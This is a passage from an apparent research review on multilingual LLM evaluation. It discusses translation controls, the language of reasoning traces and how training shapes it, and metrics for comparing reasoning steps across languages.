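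Some of this is probably ordinary disagreement between people, because different students rated the English and translated versions of each scenario. Ticona and Anastasopoulos suggest that poor translation of words such as "immediately" may have contributed to the most extreme drops. These figures also can't be fairly compared with the model's, because the researchers averaged the model's ratings over 13 languages before comparing them with English, which hides differences between those languages.

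They attribute the model's changes "largely" to translation quality, but acknowledge that they had too little data to test whether worse translations led to bigger changes. Their examples only partly support this explanation. The Marathi message about strong winds leaves out the request for help, but the one about the gas leak keeps the word for "urgently", and the model still rated it low.

The model's weakness is at least as likely a cause. Of the six languages in the table, Llama 3.2 officially supports only English and Spanish. It gave valid ratings for at least 80% of scenarios in only 14 of the 30 languages. Even in English, it used only the top three of the six levels, although the scenarios were meant to cover them all. Results from a model this small are weak evidence of how larger ones would behave.

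### Controls that separate translation from language

The easiest control is back-translation, which means translating the question back into English and comparing it with the original. This exposes errors like the missing "not" in the German scouts problem. Plaza and colleagues also suggest giving the back-translated question to the model. If the model answers it differently from the original, the translation is probably at fault. Wong used the same idea on the Japanese description of the headache patient.

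But back-translation can miss a loss of meaning. The literal Spanish for "American multiplication table" translates back into the same English phrase, so the question would pass the check. The Korean word for "sir" could come back as "sir" too. Translating back can also introduce new errors.

A bilingual reviewer could catch translation problems. For *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of common sense in over 100 languages, speakers checked that each translation had the right meaning, sounded natural and kept the same correct answer. But reviewers also make mistakes, and some changed the English to match the machine translation instead of correcting the translation.

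A stricter form of review is to have people answer the translated questions afresh. Their answers should be compared with answers to the original questions, because people disagree with answer keys even in the original language. When two bilingual annotators did this for *XNLI* (2018), a set of inference questions in 15 languages, they matched the original label 85% of the time in English and 83% in French. Most of the 17% disagreement in French therefore probably didn't come from translation.

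*OCNLI* (2020) reports that five annotators' majority label matched the original only 67% of the time for sentence pairs in the Chinese part of XNLI, which were translated from English, compared with at least 88% for pairs written in Chinese. The annotators did not relabel the English versions, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from translation.

Translating the same questions a second time shows how much the result depends on the translation. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, gave 25 models the same questions in English, in an existing human translation and in a new translation by a language model. On XNLI, average accuracy was 91.2% in English, 81.2% with the human translations and 87.1% with the new ones. Changing the translator therefore removed more than half of the gap with English. On Belebele, a reading comprehension test, it removed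 about three quarters. The new translations gave higher scores in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language, but the difference was statistically significant in only 12.

Du and colleagues think the new translations were easier because they stayed close to the English. If so, the translations would understate how difficult ordinary text in other languages is. But they may also have been more accurate, which is plausible given the poor result for Chinese XNLI. We can't tell which explanation is right by comparing scores. Two translators may also make the same mistake if the English is ambiguous.

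Questions written natively in each language avoid translation, but they are not the same questions. *XNLIeu* (2024) provides Basque inference questions in three forms: machine-translated, corrected by hand, and written from scratch. If a model does worse on the last set, the cause could be that it handles natural Basque less well than translated Basque, or that the questions are harder.

For *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), native speakers of German and Spanish memorised what a task required and then described it in their own words. This method removes the English phrasing without changing the task, but two people may still describe the same task differently.

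Researchers can also start from questions originally written in other languages and translate them into English. In *CulturALL* (2026), a test of culturally specific tasks in 14 languages, accuracy was 36.4% on the English translations, 8.08% lower than on the originals. Models usually do best in English, so something in the originals must have helped. The translation may have lost a nuance, or the model may have used the original language to infer which culture the question was about.

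None of these controls measures how much a model's answer would change if the prompt were reworded or simply run again. Researchers need paraphrases within one language to measure the first effect and repeated runs of an identical prompt to measure the second. Sun and colleagues used English paraphrases to measure the effect of rewording on reasoning traces.

### How much verdicts change within English

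Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured both effects on moral verdicts. They collected 2,939 posts about personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B could assign fault to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote the posts. Two people checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all kept the central conflict.

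Small edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%. The third-person version changed the most, at 27.3%.

To measure chance, van Nuenen and Sachdeva put each original post to each model three times. The three verdicts disagreed in 8.3% of cases on average, and they conclude that the small edits had little effect beyond chance. This comparison overstates chance, because three runs are more likely to disagree with each other than a new run is to differ from their majority. If a model chooses between two verdicts and gives the less common one 10% of the time, three runs will disagree 27% of the time, but a fourth will differ from their majority only about 12% of the time. The small edits therefore probably did have some effect. For GPT-4.1, the effect is clear even without correcting for this, because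 the edits changed 7.3% of its verdicts, while its three runs disagreed in only 3.9% of cases.

The effect of point of view is well above chance for every model, from 17.2% of verdicts for GPT-4.1 to 30.2% for Qwen. It may not come from point of view alone, because the rewritten posts also dropped the forum's jargon, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that a retelling can subtly change how responsible someone seems. A translator can do the same by choosing a more formal tone or a passive verb.

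How often verdicts changed also depended on the kind of case. Across all the edits, including some that added new claims about who was to blame, verdicts that no one was at fault changed 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts against the other party. A multilingual test with many borderline dilemmas would therefore show more disagreement between languages, even if language had no special effect.

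Changing the instructions affected verdicts about as much as changing the point of view. When the models had to explain themselves before giving a verdict instead of after, 22.8% of verdicts on the original posts changed. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions, changed 22.5%. If researchers translate the instructions along with the dilemma, as Ticona and Anastasopoulos did with their crisis scenarios, either translation could have changed the answer.

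## Which language models reason in, and what happens when they are made to switch

A model asked a question in Spanish may still write its reasoning trace in English. This happens often with reasoning models, which developers train to write a long trace before answering. A Spanish speaker who wants to check the answer may then be unable to read the reasoning. If the model reasons in English about both the English and Spanish versions of a question, researchers also can't learn from the two traces how it reasons in Spanish.

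### The default reasoning language

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, gave 70 competition maths problems to Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 16 attempts at each. The instructions were in the problem's language and asked the model to reason in that language. It almost always did so for Chinese and Russian. For Spanish, French and Arabic, at most 0.1% of its reasoning traces were mainly in the requested language, and nearly all the others were in English.

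In Swedish, Qwen3-8B solved 94.3% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, slightly more than in English, but none of its correct solutions had a Swedish trace. Checking only the answers would not have revealed this. Qwen3-8B reasoned in Russian only 34.6% of the time, compared with 99.2% for the smaller Qwen3-4B.

Models sometimes fall back on a language other than English. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on problems from AIME, an American maths competition. When they asked a 32-billion-parameter model in French to reason in French, about 97% of its traces were in English. When they asked it in Japanese to reason in Japanese, about 80% were in Chinese and only 9% in Japanese. But it reasoned in Russian almost every time they asked it to.

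The reasoning language can also change with the difficulty of the problem. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, told a 7-billion-parameter model, also trained on R1's output, to reason and answer in the language of the question. On school maths it nearly always did. On problems from the next level up, which covers high school and university, it mostly stopped:

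| Language | Traces in that language: easy problems | Medium problems | Accuracy: easy problems | Medium problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 97.9% | 1.6% | 47.5% | 50.9% |
| Telugu | 99.2% | 11.7% | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| Swahili | 89.9% | 1.9% | 4.5% | 35.7% |

Accuracy rose as the problems got harder, when it normally falls. Shafique and Marchisio attribute this to the model switching to a language in which it reasons better. The two levels contain different problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, but it is hard to see what else would make a model eight times as accurate on harder questions in Swahili.

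This model reasons in Bengali on school maths but not on harder problems, where a reader has more need to check the steps. A developer who tested it only on school maths would miss this difference.

### Why training leads to English, Chinese or a mixture

DeepSeek's account of how it trained R1 shows how a model can come to favour one language without anyone intending it. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe an early version called R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts. A program gave each attempt a reward for having the correct final answer and the required format, then compared it with the rest of the group:

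advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training made attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The language of the trace didn't affect the reward, but if a model's English attempts are correct more often than its Hindi ones, this procedure will still make English more common.

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single trace. Guo and colleagues suggest that this is because its original training text was mostly in those two languages. For R1 itself, they added a second reward:

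language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

A trace of 500 words with 400 in the target language would therefore earn 0.8. To see whether the language reward hurt performance, they trained a smaller model with and without it. The traces became steadily more mixed in language without the reward. Adding it kept them in one language, with about the same maths scores and slightly lower coding scores.

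The reward did not solve the problem for most languages. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1 is optimised for Chinese and English, and may reason and respond in English when someone writes in another language.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, cite the lower scores as a sign that mixing languages helps models reason. This is weak evidence on its own, since the maths scores barely changed, but they also ran their own tests. They first used 500 maths problems in Chinese to find the stage of training at which mixing appears. A Qwen model trained only to predict text mixed languages on 14.8% of the problems. A version trained further on human-approved answers did so on 8.8%. QwQ-32B-Preview, a related model also trained by reinforcement learning for correct answers, did so on 77.4%. When the problems were in English, it mixed languages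 on 0.6%.

They also followed another model through reinforcement learning. Its mixed-language attempts were correct more often than the single-language attempts in the same group, which gave them a higher advantage and made them more common.

DeepSeek's own models fit this account less well. In the same test, R1-Zero mixed languages on 10.9% of the Chinese problems and R1 on 27.1%, although only R1 was trained with the language reward. Li, Xin and colleagues think this may be because they always took the model's most likely next word instead of sampling.

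Most of the mixing was brief. Only about 4% of the text that QwQ-32B-Preview wrote for Chinese problems was in another language. The model might give the name of a theorem in English, or use the English word "undefined" for a division by zero because the Chinese equivalents are longer and more ambiguous. When it was stuck, it sometimes switched to English completely, but it often still failed to solve the problem.

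To test whether mixing languages helps, Li, Xin and colleagues blocked every English word so that the model had to continue in Chinese. Accuracy on the 500 maths problems fell by 5.6 percentage points, though part of that loss may have come from the blocking itself disrupting the model's reasoning. But on fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance exam, the same restriction made the model more accurate. These problems probably appear mostly in Chinese in the training data, yet the model still tended to switch to English. Training can evidently lead a model to use English even where Chinese would work better.

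### Instructions and opening phrases

Researchers commonly control the reasoning language in two ways. They can add an instruction to the prompt, such as the German for "Please always think in German". Or they can write the first words of the reasoning trace themselves, such as the German for "By request, I will begin to think in German", and let the model continue. Writing the first words usually works better because a model is most likely to continue German text in German.

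Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared the two methods on MMMLU, the multilingual set of exam questions. They measured compliance, the share of sentences in the trace that were in the requested language. These are four of their results, for two models trained on R1's output:

| Model and language | Compliance: instruction | Opening phrase | Accuracy: instruction | Opening phrase |
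|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-70B, Bengali | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| R1-Qwen-14B, Bengali | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| R1-Qwen-14B, Yoruba | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| R1-Qwen-14B, English | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that forcing a model to reason in the user's language often makes it less accurate. This holds for R1-Qwen-14B, whose accuracy fell in 12 of the 14 languages other than English. But R1-Llama-70B's accuracy rose in eight, fell in four and stayed the same in two. In Bengali, the two models' accuracy changed by large amounts in opposite directions.

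In the English row, R1-Qwen-14B reasoned in English under both methods, so its drop from 0.76 to 0.72 must come from the wording of the prompt or from chance. Differences of a few points in other languages could have the same causes. The Yoruba result is also less informative because the questions have four options. An accuracy of 0.23 is about what guessing would produce, and 0.31 is not much better.

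Qi and colleagues found a more consistent cost on harder questions. They tried both methods on AIME, on graduate-level science questions, and on the grade-school problems of MGSM. These are the averages over 11 languages for the 32-billion-parameter model:

| Questions | Traces in the requested language: instruction | Opening phrase | Accuracy: instruction | Opening phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
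| AIME | 46.3% | 97.9% | 25.5% | 17.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 42.3% | 96.6% | 40.3% | 33.4% |
| Grade-school maths | 94.0% | 98.8% | 70.2% | 71.7% |

On grade-school maths, the model already followed the instruction nearly every time, so the opening phrase could raise that rate only slightly. On AIME, the model lost a third of its accuracy. The five other models Qi and colleagues tested all lost accuracy on all three sets of questions, though usually less on grade-school maths.

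### Understanding the question and reasoning about it

A model that fails a Telugu question may have misunderstood the question, or it may have understood it but reasoned badly in Telugu. To separate these explanations, Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, tested English questions with English reasoning, translated questions with English reasoning, and translated questions with reasoning in the question's language. The gap between the first two measures how much performance drops when the question is translated, and the gap between the last two measures the further drop when the reasoning language changes as well.

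They tested nine languages besides English. One of their models, Qwen3-8B-Base, had learned to write long traces from 20,000 English examples. It solved 94.6% of a set of 500 English maths problems when it reasoned in English. With translated problems, its accuracy was:

| Language of the problem | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in the language of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| French | 94.4% | 89.2% |
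| Thai | 91.6% | 77.4% |
| Marathi | 89.8% | 45.6% |
| Telugu | 90.2% | 30.0% |
| Swahili | 71.4% | 21.2% |

In Telugu, translating the question lowered the model's score by 4.4 points, and changing the reasoning language lowered it by another 60.2. In Swahili, the two drops were 23.2 and 50.2 points. Barua and colleagues used machine translation, so errors in the questions may account for part of the first drop. They cannot explain the second, because the model received the same translated question whichever language it reasoned in.

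Barua and colleagues looked at four stages of a model's development, starting with size, to see why models lose accuracy when they reason in languages other than English. They compared models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained on R1's traces. On AIME problems in most high- and mid-resource languages, the larger models came close to their English scores if they reasoned in English. They were still much less accurate when they reasoned in the language of the problem. When it reasoned in the problem's language, the 32-billion-parameter model did no better in any of the nine languages than the 7-billion-parameter model did entirely in English.

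The next stage was pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Extra pretraining on maths in English and Chinese slightly improved most scores when the model reasoned in English. But when it reasoned in French about French problems, accuracy fell from 67.2% to 21.2%. In Chinese, it fell from 76.2% to 39.8%, even though the extra text was partly Chinese. Pretraining on text in many languages seemed to help understanding and reasoning, although the models in this comparison also differed in other ways.

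After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on examples of what it should write. A small number of examples in the target language can help more than a much larger number in English. On a set of general knowledge and reasoning questions, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning traces translated into Telugu reached 34.0% accuracy in Telugu, compared with 15.5% after fine-tuning on 20,000 English traces. In French, the translated traces led to lower accuracy than the English ones, 59.5% compared with 66.2%. A low-resource language such as Telugu apparently needs its own examples, while French can benefit from what the model learns in English.

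The last stage was inference, when the finished model answers questions. Barua and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the errors of a 70-billion-parameter model on AIME problems. Failures to produce a proper output, such as endless repetition, made up 0.7% of the model's errors when it reasoned in English and 11.3% when it reasoned in the language of the problem. Some of the lost accuracy therefore comes from the model's difficulty in writing long text in that language at all.

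Barua and colleagues think long traces explain why the loss is so large, since earlier work with short traces had found that understanding the question mattered more. They also found that reasoning in the language of the question was sometimes more accurate than reasoning in English. This may help explain R1-Llama-70B's gains on MMMLU, where many questions test recall and need fewer steps than a competition problem.

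### Whether training can remove the cost

Qi and colleagues further trained a 7-billion-parameter model on as few as 100 worked solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. The model became more likely to reason in the requested language, but it still lost accuracy.

The 2026 study by Li, Li and colleagues tracked the cost through several stages of training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on about 43,000 maths traces, most of them translated from English, in six languages. They then continued with reinforcement learning in two ways, one rewarding only correct answers and the other also rewarding the right language. The figures are averages for Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian:

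| Version of the model | Traces in the requested language | Correct answers | Unfinished attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 39.8% | 76.2% | 4.7% |
| After fine-tuning | 99.4% | 61.4% | 21.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then rewards for correct answers only | 8.7% | 60.5% | 0.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then rewards for correct answers and language | 99.8% | 60.1% | 0.5% |

Fine-tuning made the model reason in the intended language, but accuracy fell by almost 15 points. The researchers also fine-tuned a copy of the model on English traces alone, and accuracy in English fell by about 12 points with either set of traces. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from fine-tuning a model that had already had extensive maths training, rather than from the change of language. This does not explain the unfinished attempts, which became more common in every language except English, mostly because the model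 repeated itself until it ran out of space.

The last two rows are the best evidence that a model does not have to lose accuracy by reasoning in the user's language. Both versions started from the same fine-tuned model and reached almost the same accuracy, though one reasoned mostly in English and the other in the language of the question. But neither regained the released model's accuracy, and the result comes from one training run of each kind and 70 problems.

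The third row also supports the explanation of how English becomes the default. The model had just learned to reason in all six languages, but it went back to English when training rewarded only correct answers. Its attempts in other languages were more likely to end in repetition and receive no reward, which probably gave English an advantage early in training.

Rewarding the language had a side effect. At first, the researchers gave 70% of the reward for a correct answer and 30% for the language of the trace, so a wrong answer in perfect French still earned 0.3. Wrong answers collected between 44% and 82% of all the reward paid during this phase. The researchers then changed the formula:

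reward = correctness × (0.7 + 0.3 × language score)

After this change, a wrong answer earned no reward in any language. DeepSeek had also added its language reward to the others, so R1 could have earned some reward for a wrong answer in the right language.

Even the final model had learned to reason in the language of the problem, rather than the language requested. When the problem was in English and the instruction asked for reasoning in Chinese, Spanish, French or Arabic, the model complied at most 2.5% of the time. This makes it harder for experiments to vary the input language and the reasoning language separately, because an instruction alone may not change the reasoning language.

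### What a reader gets to see

A model can answer in the user's language even when it reasons in another. Shafique and Marchisio found that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a larger relative of Qwen3-4B, never reasoned in Arabic at any difficulty. Yet even on the hardest problems, at least 90% of its final answers in each of the eight languages tested were in the language requested. Someone who asks in Arabic therefore gets an English trace followed by an Arabic answer. Any explanation in that answer is a second stated reason, which may leave out steps from the trace or describe them differently. On medium problems in Bengali, the 7-billion-parameter model gave only 0.5% of its final answers in Bengali, so the reader would usually get neither the trace nor the answer in that language.

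The trace and the final answer can also differ because developers train them differently. When DeepSeek trained R1 to be helpful, it scored only the summary that follows the trace, partly to avoid interfering with the reasoning. This training therefore pushed the summary, more than the trace, toward what appeals to readers, which could make the summary more plausible without making it more faithful.

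Some companies hide the raw trace from users. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it showed a summary written by a model instead. A Hindi summary of an English trace both shortens and translates it. If the Hindi summary gives different reasons from an English summary of the same case, a user cannot tell whether the traces differed or only the summaries did.

A reader with access to the full English trace could have it translated, which would keep all the steps but could introduce errors as serious as the missing "not" in the German scouts problem. Forcing the model to reason in the reader's language avoids translation, but it can change the answer. When Zhao and colleagues made R1-Qwen-14B reason in Bengali, its accuracy fell by 22 points, so at least 22% of its answers went from right to wrong. The Bengali traces for those questions may accurately describe how the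 model reached its new answers, but they cannot explain the answers it gave when it was free to reason in English.

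## Comparing the reasoning step by step

When a model reasons in the language of the question, researchers can compare its traces directly. Sun and colleagues, whose study includes the seed and gas examples, measured how much two traces have in common when both lead to the correct answer. Others have studied whether a trace supports the answer that follows it and which kinds of trace tend to lead to correct answers in each language.

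### The traces

Sun and colleagues tested six models: two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Haiku 4.5), two sizes of Qwen3 (32 and 235 billion parameters), GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model answered 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. MMLU-ProX has multiple-choice exam questions, StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that need general knowledge and common sense, and SciBench has college-level science problems. The seven languages were Arabic, English, Spanish, Hindi, Russian, Vietnamese and Chinese, which make 21 pairs.

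The models had to write their reasoning as numbered steps in the language of the question. The labels ("Step 1:", "Step 2:") stayed in English so that a program could split every trace the same way. The models' reasoning modes were off, so these are fairly short worked answers rather than the long traces that reasoning models produce.

They compared two traces only if both led to the correct answer, so a wrong answer in one language can't explain the differences they found. They also had a language model check the traces, and dropped a question if the model flagged any of its traces as invalid. Between 268 and 451 of the 500 questions remained, depending on the model and benchmark. This filtering removed many hard questions, on which traces tend to differ more, so the results probably understate how much traces differ in general.

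### How the comparison works

The comparison starts with single sentences. Like Xing and colleagues, Sun and colleagues used an encoder, a program that turns text into lists of numbers, and measured how similar the lists were. But the similarity between two lists also depends on which languages the sentences are in. In Claude Opus 4.6's StrategyQA traces, sentences from different questions had an average similarity of 0.16 in one pair of languages and 0.38 in another.

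Sun and colleagues therefore rescaled the similarities for each pair of languages. The bottom of the new scale is the average similarity between sentences from different questions, and the top is the 90th percentile of similarity between sentences and their machine translations.

calibrated similarity = (raw similarity − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A rescaled similarity below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. With a floor of 0.20 and a ceiling of 0.95, a raw similarity of 0.65 becomes (0.65 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20), or 0.6.

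To compare two steps, the program matches each sentence in one step with the closest sentence in the other and averages how close the matches are. It then does the same in the opposite direction and combines the two averages. It repeats this for every pair of steps.

An example from *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2026) illustrates the next stage of the comparison. The paper prints a small model's solutions, in English and Bengali, to a problem about an egg farm. Lloyd's chickens lay 252 eggs a day, he sells them for $2 a dozen, and the question is how much he makes in a week. The model correctly answered $294 in both languages but used different steps. The steps below are the model's, with the arithmetic written out, but the similarities are invented.

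| | Bengali 1: $2 ÷ 12 = $1/6 per egg | Bengali 2: 252 × $1/6 = $42 a day | Bengali 3: $42 × 7 = $294 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| English 1: 252 × 7 = 1,764 eggs a week | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| English 2: 1,764 ÷ 12 = 147 dozen | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| English 3: 147 × $2 = $294 a week | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The content score, S, uses only each step's best match. The best matches for the English steps are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.6 (P). The best matches for the Bengali steps are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, which also average 0.6 (R).

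S = 2PR / (P + R) = 0.6

S runs from 0 to 1 and does not depend on the order of the steps. If one trace splits a step in two, both halves can match the same step in the other trace, so S falls only a little.

The order score, τ (tau), runs from −1 to 1. For every pair of steps in one trace, it checks whether their matches come in the same order in the other trace. A pair counts as +1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed, and 0 if both steps match the same step. English steps 1 and 2 match Bengali steps 3 and 1, so they are reversed. English steps 2 and 3 match Bengali steps 1 and 3, so they are in order.

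English step 3 also partly matches Bengali step 2. Sun and colleagues divide a step between several matches by cubing the similarities and using the results as weights. Here 0.4³ is 0.064 and 0.8³ is 0.512, so Bengali step 2 gets a weight of 1/9 and Bengali step 3 gets 8/9. English steps 1 and 3 therefore mostly match the same Bengali step, but 1/9 of the weight is on a reversed order, so this pair scores −1/9. The average over the three pairs is (−1 + 1 − 1/9)/3, or about −0.04. The same calculation from Bengali to English gives 0.56, and τ is the average of the two results, 0.26.

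The third score, H, compares whole traces without dividing them into steps. An encoder that can handle long texts turns each trace into one list of numbers, and H is the similarity between the two lists. This is a common way to compare answers in different languages. The egg traces share a farm, a price and a total, so their H would probably be high.

To check that the scores respond to the right things, Sun and colleagues took an English trace about whether Aristotle could have used a laptop and compared it with several Chinese versions:

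| Chinese version | S | τ | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translation | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Same steps in reverse order | 0.86 | −0.96 | 0.83 |
| One step left out | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| General claims in place of specific dates | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Unrelated trace about corporate governance | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

H hardly changed when the steps were reversed or when one was missing. The last row also shows why τ means little without S, since two traces with almost nothing in common still got a τ of 0.50.

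### What the scores were

These are the ranges of the six models' average scores on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | H | S | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-ProX | 0.787–0.800 | 0.513–0.569 | 0.348–0.469 |
| SciBench | 0.770–0.796 | 0.502–0.629 | 0.321–0.470 |
| StrategyQA | 0.793–0.857 | 0.515–0.598 | 0.307–0.418 |

Overall, H ranged from 0.770 to 0.857, S from 0.502 to 0.629, and τ from 0.307 to 0.470. Judged by H alone, many of these pairs would look about as close as the direct translation in the Aristotle test.

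One StrategyQA question was whether it is safe to wear sandals in snow. The model's answer was no in both English and Spanish. H was 0.875, but S was only 0.338 and τ was close to zero. Only the English trace included the question of whether thick socks would help, and only the Spanish trace included a comparison of sandals with winter boots.

H and S come from different encoders, and only S is calibrated, so the table doesn't show that traces are about 80% alike as texts and 55% alike in their steps. When Sun and colleagues recalculated S for the same Claude Opus 4.6 traces with two other encoders, the average gap between H and S changed from 0.207 to 0.225 with one and to 0.125 with the other.

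Their own examples give another reason not to rely on the levels. The gas traces use the same calculations, while the seed traces differ in substance, so S should be higher for the gas traces. Instead, it was 0.269 for the gas traces and 0.384 for the seed traces. S isn't strictly comparable between different pairs of languages, but no cutoff on this scale would separate the two examples correctly.

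Sun and colleagues therefore rely on rankings within one model, benchmark and pair of languages. Calibration rescales all the sentence similarities in such a group in the same way, so it barely changes the ranking. Suppose a group has 400 pairs of traces, and we pick the 100 with the highest H. All 100 would also be in the top quarter for S if the two scores ranked the pairs identically, but only about 25 would be if the scores were unrelated.

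Between 52.1% and 67.3% of the pairs in the top quarter for H fell outside the top quarter for S. The other 33% to 48% were in the top quarter for both, which is better than chance but not by much. On average, about 12% of the pairs in the top quarter for H were in the bottom quarter for S. The result was similar with the other two encoders, including one that produced both H and S. A company that used whole-text similarity to check whether its model gives all its customers the same explanations would miss many of the differences.

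### How much traces differ within English

A model might also reason differently about two English versions of a question, so these results don't show that language causes the differences. To test this, Sun and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 reword English questions as thoroughly as possible without changing their meaning. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered both versions. For each of 337 questions, the researchers compared S for the two English traces with the average S between the original English trace and those in other languages.

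S was on average 0.090 higher within English, and it was higher for 272 of the 337 questions. The difference varied from 0.041 to 0.136, depending on the model and benchmark. Because this comparison involves different pairs of languages, calibration can distort it. Sun and colleagues estimate that calibration favoured the English pairs by at most 0.024, and the difference remained after they subtracted this.

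Language therefore seems to affect S, but rewording affects it too. Average S was 0.59 to 0.70 for two English traces, and 0.51 to 0.58 for an English trace and one in another language. Even two English traces scored well below the direct translation in the Aristotle test. H was also a poor guide to S within English, where 41.2% to 60.0% of the pairs in the top quarter for H were outside the top quarter for S.

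The extra difference of 0.09 is weak evidence against the hypothesis that the computation is shared and only the wording differs. Calibration fixes only the two ends of the similarity scale, so the encoder may still recognise a partial match between two English sentences better than one between an English and a Hindi sentence. The control also covered only two of the six models and reworded each question only once.

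### Where traces differ and on which questions

The last step usually differed most between languages, although every pair of traces reached the same answer. When Sun and colleagues matched each English step with its closest counterpart in the other language, the last step scored 0.042 lower than the middle ones. The gap grew to 0.058 when both traces had the same number of steps, so an unmatched extra step at the end doesn't explain it. Short steps explain some of the gap, which on StrategyQA was 0.093 when the English steps were short and 0.021 when they were long.

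Traces also differed slightly more on harder questions. Sun and colleagues counted a question as harder when a model answered it correctly in fewer of the seven languages. For English paired with Chinese or Spanish, average S was 0.526 on questions answered correctly in only two languages and 0.579 on those answered correctly in all seven.

A low S mainly indicates a hard question, which matters for anyone hoping to use S to find mistakes. Of the 11,401 pairs with matching answers, the 225 that shared a wrong answer had a lower S than the correct pairs, but most of that gap disappeared for questions of equal difficulty.

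It could still help reviewers decide what to check first. The quarter of pairs with the lowest S contained 44.0% of the shared errors, compared with 28.9% for the quarter with the lowest H. But errors were rare, so only about 3.5% of the pairs in the lowest-S quarter would be wrong, and a reviewer would spend most of the time reading correct answers. Two correct traces can also differ for good reasons, as the egg-farm solutions do.

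### What bilingual readers thought

To test whether S picks up differences that readers notice, Sun and colleagues asked bilingual volunteers to read 60 English–Chinese and 60 English–Spanish pairs of traces from Claude Opus 4.6, without seeing the scores. The volunteers judged whether the reasoning in each pair was the same, partially different or substantially different.

The volunteers' judgments correlated with S at 0.37 for Chinese and 0.44 for Spanish. The correlations with τ were similar, at 0.42 and 0.38, while those with H were close to zero. When S was low, the volunteers mostly reported missing content or steps that were divided or ordered differently. They seldom reported only a difference in wording.

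These correlations are moderate, partly because the volunteers often disagreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.41 for Chinese and 0.58 for Spanish. GPT-5.6 did worse when given the same instructions for the Chinese pairs. Its judgments had a correlation of only 0.24 with the volunteers', and it never chose "substantially different".

The volunteers' average ratings do not clearly show that language makes a difference. If "same" counts as 2 and "substantially different" as 0, English–Chinese pairs averaged 1.29 and English–Spanish pairs 1.28. Both groups also rated 12 English–English pairs, which averaged 1.36 and 1.31 respectively. Twelve pairs are too few to rule out that readers see an effect of language, but the ratings don't independently support the effect that Sun and colleagues measured with S.

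All these results are about the text of the traces. Sun and colleagues did not examine the models' internal activity, and they make no claim about whether either trace in a pair is faithful.

### Whether the reasons support the answer

A trace's steps can also fail to support the answer the model gives. Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beg to Differ*, using English, Spanish, Ukrainian, Arabic, Hindi and Korean. They gave six Llama and Qwen models multiple-choice questions from a multilingual version of MMLU, mostly on fact-based subjects such as history and politics. They translated each trace into English and removed the final answer. A reader then chose the option that the remaining text supported, or marked the trace as inconclusive. If the reader's choice didn't match the model's answer, the trace counted as inconsistent.

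Two people did this for a small sample, with 72 annotations in all. They chose the same option 80% of the time, which suggests the task is reasonably clear. They agreed 69.7% of the time on whether the reasoning was coherent.

For the full set of about 66,000 traces, the reader was Llama-4-Scout, which was also one of the six models tested. Ovalle and colleagues found inconsistent traces about twice as often in the four languages with non-Latin scripts as in English and Spanish. Averaged over the six models, their figures are:

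| Language | Inconsistent traces: all answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.4% | 1.4% | 9.7% |
| Spanish | 3.1% | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Ukrainian | 3.6% | 1.3% | 13.9% |
| Arabic | 4.9% | 1.5% | 18.2% |
| Hindi | 6.2% | 1.9% | 21.4% |
| Korean | 10.9% | 7.9% | 22.5% |

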